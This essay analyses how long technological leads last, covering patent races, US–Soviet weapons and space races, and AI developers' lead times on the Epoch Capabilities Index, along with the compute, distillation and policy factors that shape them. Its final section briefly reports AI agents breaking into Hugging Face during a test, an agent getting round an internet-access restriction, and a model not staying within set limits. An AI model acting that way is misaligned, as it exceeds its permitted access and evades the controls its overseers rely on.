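Two-thirds of the losers in these patent races still received a patent, though a narrower one. In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of identifying cardiac events, and Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both firms got patents, but Pacesetter had to give up some of its claims. Thompson and Kuhn's 2019 slides call this pattern "Winner Takes More", in contrast to the theory that the winner takes all. The race to patent the telephone was not typical. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed on the same day, but few people now remember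 Gray, as Thompson notes in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020).

About a third of losers abandoned their applications. Thompson and Kuhn's draft gives two different figures for winners, 12 and 18 per cent. MIT Sloan, where Thompson worked, later reported that losers were almost three times as likely as winners to abandon the invention.

To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn looked only at pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other, where chance, such as a lawyer's illness, might have decided who filed first. The two firms in these pairs were very similar beforehand. Afterwards, the winners did 14 per cent more follow-on research, and their later patents stayed closer to the original invention, while the losers seem to have worked around it. Thompson and Kuhn measured research by how often a firm's later patents cited its earlier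 one, so the measure may partly reflect citing habits.

A win therefore gave a firm a slightly larger lead in that line of research, but not a lead for the whole company. Winning had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profits, and the 100 companies with the most patents won about as many of these close races as they would have by chance. Long winning or losing records were even rarer than chance would produce. Thompson and Kuhn suspect that firms that keep losing either invest more or drop out.

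The method cannot detect a race in which one firm quits before filing, which is what happens under ε-preemption. The six-month comparison also excludes races that one firm won by a wide margin. Thompson and Kuhn have shown that many races stay close to the end, but nobody knows how many others ended early because one firm had a small head start.

### How quickly the second state followed

Several of the best-known technology races took place between the United States and the Soviet Union. Bostrom lists the years in which countries acquired various strategic technologies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The dates of the first tests and flights give more precise delays:

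| Capability | First | Second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, any large fusion device | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
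| Human in space | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 | 23 days |
| Human in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |

Two of the four delays depend heavily on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb, which can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, until 1955. But the American device of 1952 was the size of a small building and needed refrigeration equipment, so it could not be used as a weapon. If the race was for a fusion bomb that an aircraft could carry, the Soviet Union had a good claim to be ahead in 1953. In space, Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight in May 1961 did not reach orbit. Yuri Gagarin had already orbited the Earth, and the United States took another nine months to put an astronaut into orbit.

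These delays are short compared with the years that rival firms often took to enter each other's markets, probably because both governments were willing to spend enormous sums to catch up quickly. The Soviet Union also had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, and its first bomb was nearly a copy of an American design.

However, the table has its own survivor problem, because it contains only races that the follower finished. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, but the Soviet Union, which had been ahead in space for years, gave up without doing so. Leaving out such cases makes followers look more successful than they were. The table also covers only two countries over 17 years, and the same rivalry drove every race in it.

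### Why the atomic monopoly did not bring dominance

For four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It used them against Japan, but did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own bomb. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether it could have. JoshuaFox argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs while its enemy was off balance.

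Another commenter, Lumifer, doubted it. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, industry and territory to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would probably not have defeated it. It also had a strong air force and air defences, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

The size of the American arsenal supports Lumifer's view. The United States had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 in the middle of 1948, and bombers had to carry them deep into Soviet territory. In May 1949, an American military committee led by Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The gap in capability was therefore smaller than the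 word "monopoly" suggests. It grew with the stockpile, but the United States did not have hundreds of bombs until after the Soviet Union had tested its first.

The monopoly was not much use as a threat either. In 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb, and the United States responded by flying in supplies. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over a blockade would have been hard to believe, because carrying it out would have meant starting another world war three years after the last one, with Western Europe as the likely battlefield.

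Americans also thought they had more time. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. A leader that overestimates how long its lead will last has less reason to act on it. But a better estimate probably wouldn't have changed much. As the commenter Larks put it, the United States would probably have refused a gamble with an even chance of global supremacy and an even chance of destruction.

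In the same discussion, JoshuaFox cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as cases where superior technology did bring dominance. In each case, a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions. Others replied that epidemics, hostages and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards, so technology was only part of the explanation. That is a fair objection, but it also shows how a small lead in weapons can become decisive. The Spaniards didn't need enough force to defeat an empire on their own because they could exploit divisions within it. The United States had no similar divisions to exploit in the Soviet Union in 1945.

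### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

The delays in the table may be a poor guide to more recent technology. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that followers can no longer copy them quickly. In the first of the two cases they compare, Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. In the second, the American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China's attempt to match it, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017, at first with engines that fell short of what its designers wanted.

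Gilli and Gilli argue that a modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a small change to one can cause trouble in many others. Engineers learn to deal with this through years of testing, and much of what they learn stays in the organisation as tacit knowledge, which a spy can't get by stealing the plans. A follower can therefore gain a great deal of information through cyber-espionage and still be unable to build a working aircraft.

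Other scholars, including Michael Horowitz, have disputed the argument. The choice of cases is a weakness. Germany in 1906 was Britain's industrial equal, while China was much poorer than the United States when it began work on its fighter, so the longer delay may reflect differences between the followers as much as differences between the weapons. A rival can also take away a weapon's advantage without copying it. Missiles that can destroy airfields, for example, reduce the value of stealth fighters. The argument applies less well to technologies developed mostly by civilian companies, because knowledge, staff and components circulate commercially.

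The atomic bomb was among the most difficult projects of its time, and it took the Soviet Union four years with the help of stolen designs. This contradicts Gilli and Gilli less than it might seem to. Twelve years for a fighter would still be a considerable increase, but two cases a century apart cannot establish a trend.

### Where leads lasted

Lieberman and Montgomery argue that going first brings a lasting advantage only if something specific protects it. They list four possibilities:

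- The leader can keep its technology to itself.
- It can take a scarce resource, such as the best locations, before anyone else does.
- Customers would find it costly to switch to another supplier.
- The product has network effects, meaning that it becomes more valuable to each customer as more people use it.

In a study of 45 products that Lieberman and Montgomery review, pioneers on average survived for less time where network effects were stronger, although these effects are often supposed to favour whoever starts first. The effects did help pioneers that were large, or whose products were radically new or technologically advanced. In another study, strong network effects protected pioneers whose products were compatible with the previous generation but not with current rivals' products. CBS's colour television system failed largely because it could not receive existing black-and-white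 broadcasts.

A lead was also most vulnerable where products improved quickly and customers agreed about which product was better. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* studied 36 product categories and found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. In the 12 categories with data on customers' preferences, pioneers did worse where quality mattered most and better where variety did. A new flavour of biscuit attracts only the customers who prefer it, but a better computer can take customers from every existing maker.

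Firms could also lose a lead because they depended on other companies. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips. Firms that were first with a new generation of machine did badly when outside suppliers did not have the necessary masks and chemicals ready. Their followers lost little by arriving later.

In fast-moving industries, a firm could stay ahead for long only by winning each new generation of products. Samsung did this in memory chips by being the first to sell several successive generations, charging high prices while it had few competitors, and spending the profits on reaching the next generation first. Digital Equipment Corporation, a pioneer of the minicomputer, failed to do this and collapsed when personal computers took over its market. Part of the reason is that each memory chip built on the skills that had produced the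 last one, whereas success in personal computers depended on different skills and different customers.

Samsung's record comes closest to increasing dominance, because each lead funded the next. But Lieberman and Montgomery chose it as an example of success, and a firm that failed with the same strategy would be less likely to appear in a handbook. The broader studies suggest only that established leaders usually stayed ahead for years, though in most cases not much longer than luck alone would explain. Leaders were most at risk when a new generation of technology made their experience or existing sales less valuable. Among states, the follower's determination mattered more. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States because its government treated the task as essential, but it never landed a person on the Moon, where losing was embarrassing rather than dangerous.

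## How long have leads among AI developers lasted?

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The index leaves out models released before 2023, but rough provisional scores suggest that none of them had a lead comparable to GPT-4's.

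### Counting companies instead of models

A company keeps its lead when it replaces its own best model. This happened in eight of the 17 changes, all at OpenAI. The table groups the leaders by developer, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Developer in front | From | Days in front | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
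| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
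| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | Claude Fable 5 |

(Epoch AI's lists disagree by six days about when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The table uses the earlier date.)

After GPT-4, the median lead lasted 12 weeks for a company and seven for a model. Three of OpenAI's leads lasted about six months or more, while neither Anthropic nor Google ever led for as long as three months. OpenAI led for 72 per cent of the time between the end of February 2024 and the start of September 2026, and it regained the lead each time it lost it.

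OpenAI took the lead again on 3 September 2026, when it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. That lead lasted less than ten weeks. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI has also launched GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page on the model comparison site Artificial Analysis.

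The lead could change hands this often because of action-reaction, with followers working harder when they fall behind, or simply because companies release models at different times. Suppose three equally good companies each release a new model every six months, two months apart. If the newest model is always the best, every lead lasts two months, even though no company is trying harder than the others. Short leads are therefore better evidence that the top companies are close together than that followers work harder.

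Release dates may also explain some of OpenAI's long leads. OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models, and some were barely better than the one before. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points. A company that upgrades its best model every few weeks gives its rivals less time to pass it.

Even counted by company, the leader in AI has changed far more often than in the Japanese industries Sutton studied. But Sutton measured sales. Customers don't all switch to a new AI model the day it tops an index, so a company can lose the technical lead several times without losing its market.

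### When the lead is smaller than the error

Some of these changes of leader may not have happened. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which gave Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later the order had reversed, and by September it had reversed again:

| Scores as of | GPT-5.5 Pro (error range) | Claude Fable 5 (error range) | In front |
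|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 160 | 161 | Claude Fable 5 |
| July 2026 | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| September 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Claude Fable 5 |

This could happen without either model changing, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds benchmarks and models. The two models' error ranges overlap almost completely, so these scores can't establish which was better. If GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead, OpenAI led without a break from December 2025 to at least the end of August 2026, almost nine months instead of six.

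GPT-4's long lead also ended narrowly. Claude 3 Opus is 0.3 points ahead of it in the September scores, and both scores are uncertain by several points. If Claude 3 Opus was slightly worse, OpenAI's first lead lasted 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024.

One company overtook another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, but only once by enough that the error ranges didn't overlap. That was in September 2024, when o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. The other eight may still be real, since one model can be reliably better than another even if their ranges overlap somewhat. Epoch AI expects several leads would become moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version of the index with better-founded error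 estimates, which also allows direct comparisons between two models.

The most recent leads look larger. GPT-6 Astra scored about 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7 points above Astra. If the scores come from comparable versions of the index, 7 points is about half a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2's score is also higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. Extending the line that Epoch AI fitted to models released before Astra gives about 168 for mid-November, and the top of its 90 per cent range is about 174.

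### How far behind the followers are

Every model that has led the index is American. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was 7 months behind the best American one on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It measured the gap each day as the time since the best American model was last no better than the current best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

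At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. Several have done so since. The September 2026 scores show how long each of these American models stayed ahead of every Chinese one:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model with a higher score | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
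| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 |

The delay has stayed between six and nine months since o1, with no clear sign that Chinese developers are catching up or falling further behind. In the catch-up formula, a gap levels off like this when a follower does less research of its own but learns from the leader, though the scores can't show whether that is the reason here.

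Open-weight models seem to be closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that they were three months behind closed models on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026. But nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparisons by country and by openness mostly involve the same trailing models. The four-month figure is also much shorter than the nearly seven months implied by the average gap of 8 points.

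Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. On 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which scored 153.5. A direct comparison of scores therefore puts Kimi K2.6 just over six months behind.

Epoch AI's rule makes it easier for a follower to count as having caught up. Epoch resamples its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model has caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these resamples. Kimi K2.6 would probably pass this test against both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, because its error range overlaps heavily with theirs. It would then count as level with the best closed model available on 4 February 2026, the day before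 GPT-5.3 Codex came out, and its lag would be less than four months.

Epoch AI reports that the average lag would be six months if an open model had to score higher to count as having caught up. That is close to both the seven months implied by the 8-point gap and the average for Chinese models. The 5 per cent rule also makes lags appear shorter when scores are less precise, because an open model then counts as having caught up more easily. Six months is probably the better estimate of how far behind the best open models were in early 2026, and four months is the shortest plausible lag given the data.

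The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates a similar lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A follower that far behind can still be dangerous. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

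### Companies that caught up and fell back

Averages for countries and types of model hide how much individual companies move. In the September scores, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek have each come within about three points of the lead and then fallen well behind. The table compares each company's best released model with the best from anyone:

| Company | Fewest points behind | Most points behind since then | Points behind in mid-August 2026 |
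|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.6 (Grok 4, July 2025) | 10.4 (June 2026) | 6.3 |
| Meta | 1.0 (Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024) | 25.5 (April 2026) | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 (R1, January 2025) | 15.2 (April 2026) | 7.3 |

xAI was founded only in 2023, so it took about two years to come almost level with OpenAI. A late start was evidently not much of a handicap. Staying close was harder. By the following June, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved on, and xAI was 10 points behind.

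Meta's record is the most extreme. Its Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 12 points behind the leader when it was released in April 2025, and Meta had no better model in the index for another year. By then its best model only matched the leading models of September 2024, a lag of 19 months. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, cut the lag to less than five months. In a race with preemption, a follower so far behind would have quit, but Meta continued and closed most of the gap.

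In mid-August 2026, six companies were close together behind the two leaders. The best models from Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 155 and 157.5 on the index, a spread of less than two months' progress. They were five to seven points behind Claude Fable 5. Google had led the index twice in 2025, but by August its best released model scored about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Joining this second group seems much easier than moving from it into the lead, since only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever led.

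### Unreleased models and worn-out benchmarks

All these gaps are between models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a leader kept each new model to itself for five months and a follower for two, a four-month lag between their released models would mean a seven-month lag between their laboratories. Meta's recovery may also have been less sudden inside the company, since earlier versions of Muse Spark must have existed before April 2026.

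The index can lack a score even for a released model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Epoch AI's July data lists an early version of it without a score. If Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic took the lead about two months earlier than the index shows.

The choice of benchmarks probably also makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

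Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI explains that a model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its ECI rises. Near the top, where the model already answers almost every question correctly, even a large improvement barely raises its score. Combining many benchmarks helps, because harder tests can still separate models when easier ones no longer do. But the best models always have the fewest tests hard enough to show how good they are, which may be why the error range for Claude Fable 5's ECI in July 2026 extended about 8 points above its estimate but only about 3 points below.

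## What widens and what narrows the gap between AI developers?

OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score almost the same on the ECI, at 150.0 and 149.7. DeepSeek released its model eight and a half months later, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took only about a seventh as much computing power. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. DeepSeek reached OpenAI's level once it could do so with less computing power.

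A simple rule connects the two advantages. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to reach any given level falls sixfold every year. The follower can match the leader's current model once the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes about 15 months. In general,

time lead in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the compute required)

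If the requirement fell 60-fold a year, the same follower would need less than seven months. A follower gets there sooner if its compute is also growing, and later if its methods are worse. But if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and the pace of improvement stay the same, so does the time lead. To extend its lead, a leader has to increase its advantage in compute, or find better methods and keep them to itself.

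### Compute and the money to buy it

A better model can attract more customers, whose payments buy compute for the next model. Suppose a leader earns twice as much as its follower, and both spend all their revenue on compute. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, the leader is between four and five months ahead. If its better model then raises its revenue to four times the follower's, the lead doubles to about nine months. The lead stops growing when the revenue ratio stops growing, even if both companies' revenues are still rising quickly.

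So far, AI developers have not had to limit their spending to what they earn from selling AI. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion and spent $6.7 billion on research and development, according to The Information. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising revenue, and a Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Investors' and owners' willingness to spend has probably mattered at least as much as who sells the most, and it can keep a follower in the race for years.

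Customers may also give a leader useful data, such as the questions they ask and the answers they reject. There is little public evidence on how much this data helps. ChatGPT has long had more users than other chatbots, yet OpenAI has lost the technical lead several times. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) also finds that usage became more widely spread across developers on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. A strong advantage from user data should have concentrated usage instead. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so they are a poor guide to ordinary ChatGPT users.

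Governments can widen the gap by restricting who may buy chips. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on those chips and had never been money. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected China to overcome the limits by making its own chips in large numbers. He thought China's chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance.

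By the rule above, a follower that gets a third as much compute for its money is about seven months behind if the compute required falls sixfold a year, and about three months behind if it falls 60-fold. The Chinese developers' lag of six to nine months is therefore compatible with either a large effect from the controls or a small one, since these developers have also had less money than the American leaders. The controls can also change quickly. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

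### How fast the required compute falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that it falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

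Ho and colleagues start from the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the gain from extra compute alone, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute required fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But the three families gave such different values of k that the estimate could be anything from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

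The MIRI researcher used a more direct method, which was to choose a score on Artificial Analysis's index, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast that record fell. Across 12 scores, the median was a 16-fold drop in compute per year. A weighted average of nine of them gave 57-fold, which the post rounds to 60. Much of the difference between these two figures comes from the score of 45 points, where the record fell at a rate of 30,000-fold per year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that score, the weighted average is about 25-fold.

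Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of about 10. The biggest step on the way from 6 to 60 is therefore the choice between a median and an average, not a disagreement about AI. The remaining difference probably has several causes:

- Ho and colleagues measure progress among the most capable models. The MIRI researcher follows the cheapest model at each level, which is closer to what a follower wants to know.
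- Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, because the compute used to train them omits what their teachers cost. The MIRI researcher keeps them, since followers really can learn from existing models. (This may matter little, as Ho and colleagues got similar results with distilled models included.)
- Many of the later models in the MIRI data reason at length before they answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote so much more. Part of the cost had moved from training to use.

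A commenter on the full version of the MIRI post objected that the estimate depended on inefficient starting models, such as xAI's Grok 3, which later models could easily improve on. The author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, and the average fell only to 44, so the commenter withdrew the claim.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 beat xAI's Grok 4 within seven months, using about one eighty-sixth of the compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Most of that difference existed from the start, since Alibaba released a Qwen3 model in the same month as Grok 4 that scored only two points lower with about a hundredth of the compute. The 86-fold difference therefore overstates how much methods improved in those seven months.

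Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three or four times a year, though one measures the cost of running models instead of training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and the MIRI researcher's overall guess is 20, with a range of 2 to 200. At 10 to 20 times a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 9 to 12 months behind.

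### Secret methods or more compute?

Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years, the secret methods of leading American companies would be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. He also thought the companies might lose this advantage through poor security, because methods, unlike data centres, can be stolen by spies.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find more support for compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

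ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing. The period term stands for improvements that everyone shares, and the developer term for what one company consistently does better than others with the same compute.

Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of their data, y rose from 30 to 85 per cent, or by 2.5 on the scale of the equation. More compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta only 0.3. (GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.)

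The figure for compute is uncertain. Mertens and colleagues took their estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, from a website, while a commenter on the MIRI post gives 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much. With the lower figure, compute would account for 1.9 of the 2.5 under the same equation. That is still the largest share, and Mertens and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they left out all the models whose figures came from that website.

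Even so, the result explains how the frontier moved while compute grew about 5,000-fold, but not why one leading company is ahead of another with a similar budget. In Mertens and colleagues' analysis of only the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficients imply that OpenAI got about four times as much out of its compute as DeepSeek did, and about 30 times as much as Meta. These figures are imprecise, and the data leave out reasoning models. Still, the results suggest that compute determines which companies can compete at the frontier, and that methods help determine how those companies rank.

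Some methods also favour developers with more compute. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6 times less compute for the same result in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. When a method like this spreads to everyone, the biggest developer gains the most.

### Learning from a finished model

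Distillation lets a follower learn from a model without knowing how its developer made it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the figures to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models.

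There is good evidence that distillation can work. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that a Qwen model trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 solved 73 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Sixteen million exchanges would be 20 times as many examples. But DeepSeek could use R1's complete reasoning, whereas OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of its models' reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

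Distillation also makes catching up seem to take less compute than it does. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers. The model that used the least compute in that comparison is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The 50-fold figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A follower can skip that training only if someone else has already done it, so distillation is much more useful for closing a gap than for creating a new lead.

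Open-weight models give a follower even more, because anyone can continue training them. In the data Mertens and colleagues used, 770 models share 211 base models. But the leaders keep their best models closed, while most of the top Chinese developers release theirs. Open weights therefore probably help followers catch up with each other more than with the leader.

### Papers and people

Published research, like other spillovers, can help leaders as well as followers. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Leaders can slow the spread of their ideas by publishing less. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition as one reason.

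Employees take unpublished methods with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. In 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which closed most of its gap with the leaders. Meta was also spending heavily on compute, so the new staff were not the only reason. All four companies have their headquarters in California, which generally does not let an employer stop its staff from joining a competitor.

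### Do diminishing returns bring developers together?

Each further increase in compute tends to bring a smaller improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that small developers will therefore almost catch up eventually. They compare a leader that spends exponentially more on training with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Better chips and methods help both, so the meek developer keeps improving, but more slowly.

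Suppose two AI developers both start with a score of 68 per cent on a test, and each tenfold increase in effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) halves their mistakes. The leader's effective compute grows tenfold every year, and the follower's grows tenfold every two years.

| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Follower's mistakes for each of the leader's |
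|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 68% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 84% | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98% | 1.9 | 16 |

The gap in scores shrinks after the second year, but the ratio of the follower's mistakes to the leader's keeps growing. By year eight, the two models are almost equally good for someone who needs a single answer. But on a job with 100 steps that must all be right, the leader's model succeeds 88 per cent of the time and the follower's only 13 per cent.

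In a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same three researchers and their co-authors (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The ECI appears to rise with the logarithm of compute, so a meek developer would keep falling further behind on it.

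Real followers are more ambitious than the argument assumes. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4-Pro with more than twice the compute it had used for V3.2 less than five months earlier. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect small developers to become good enough for many jobs, but we can't use it to predict whether the lag between large developers will shrink.

In Raman and colleagues' model of several capabilities, diminishing returns make it easier for a developer to improve where it is weak, so rivals can converge in overall performance and still keep different strengths. On LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, and the frontier became more crowded. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because a more normal score usually follows an unusually low one.

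### Leaders that slow themselves

Many of the forces that widen or narrow the gap depend on choices, although nobody decides how fast the required compute falls. Governments set export controls and employment law. Companies decide what to publish, whose accounts to block and how much to spend, and a leader can also choose to slow down.

OpenAI paused or delayed work several times in 2026. In July it found that its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got round a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October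 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within set limits in internal tests.

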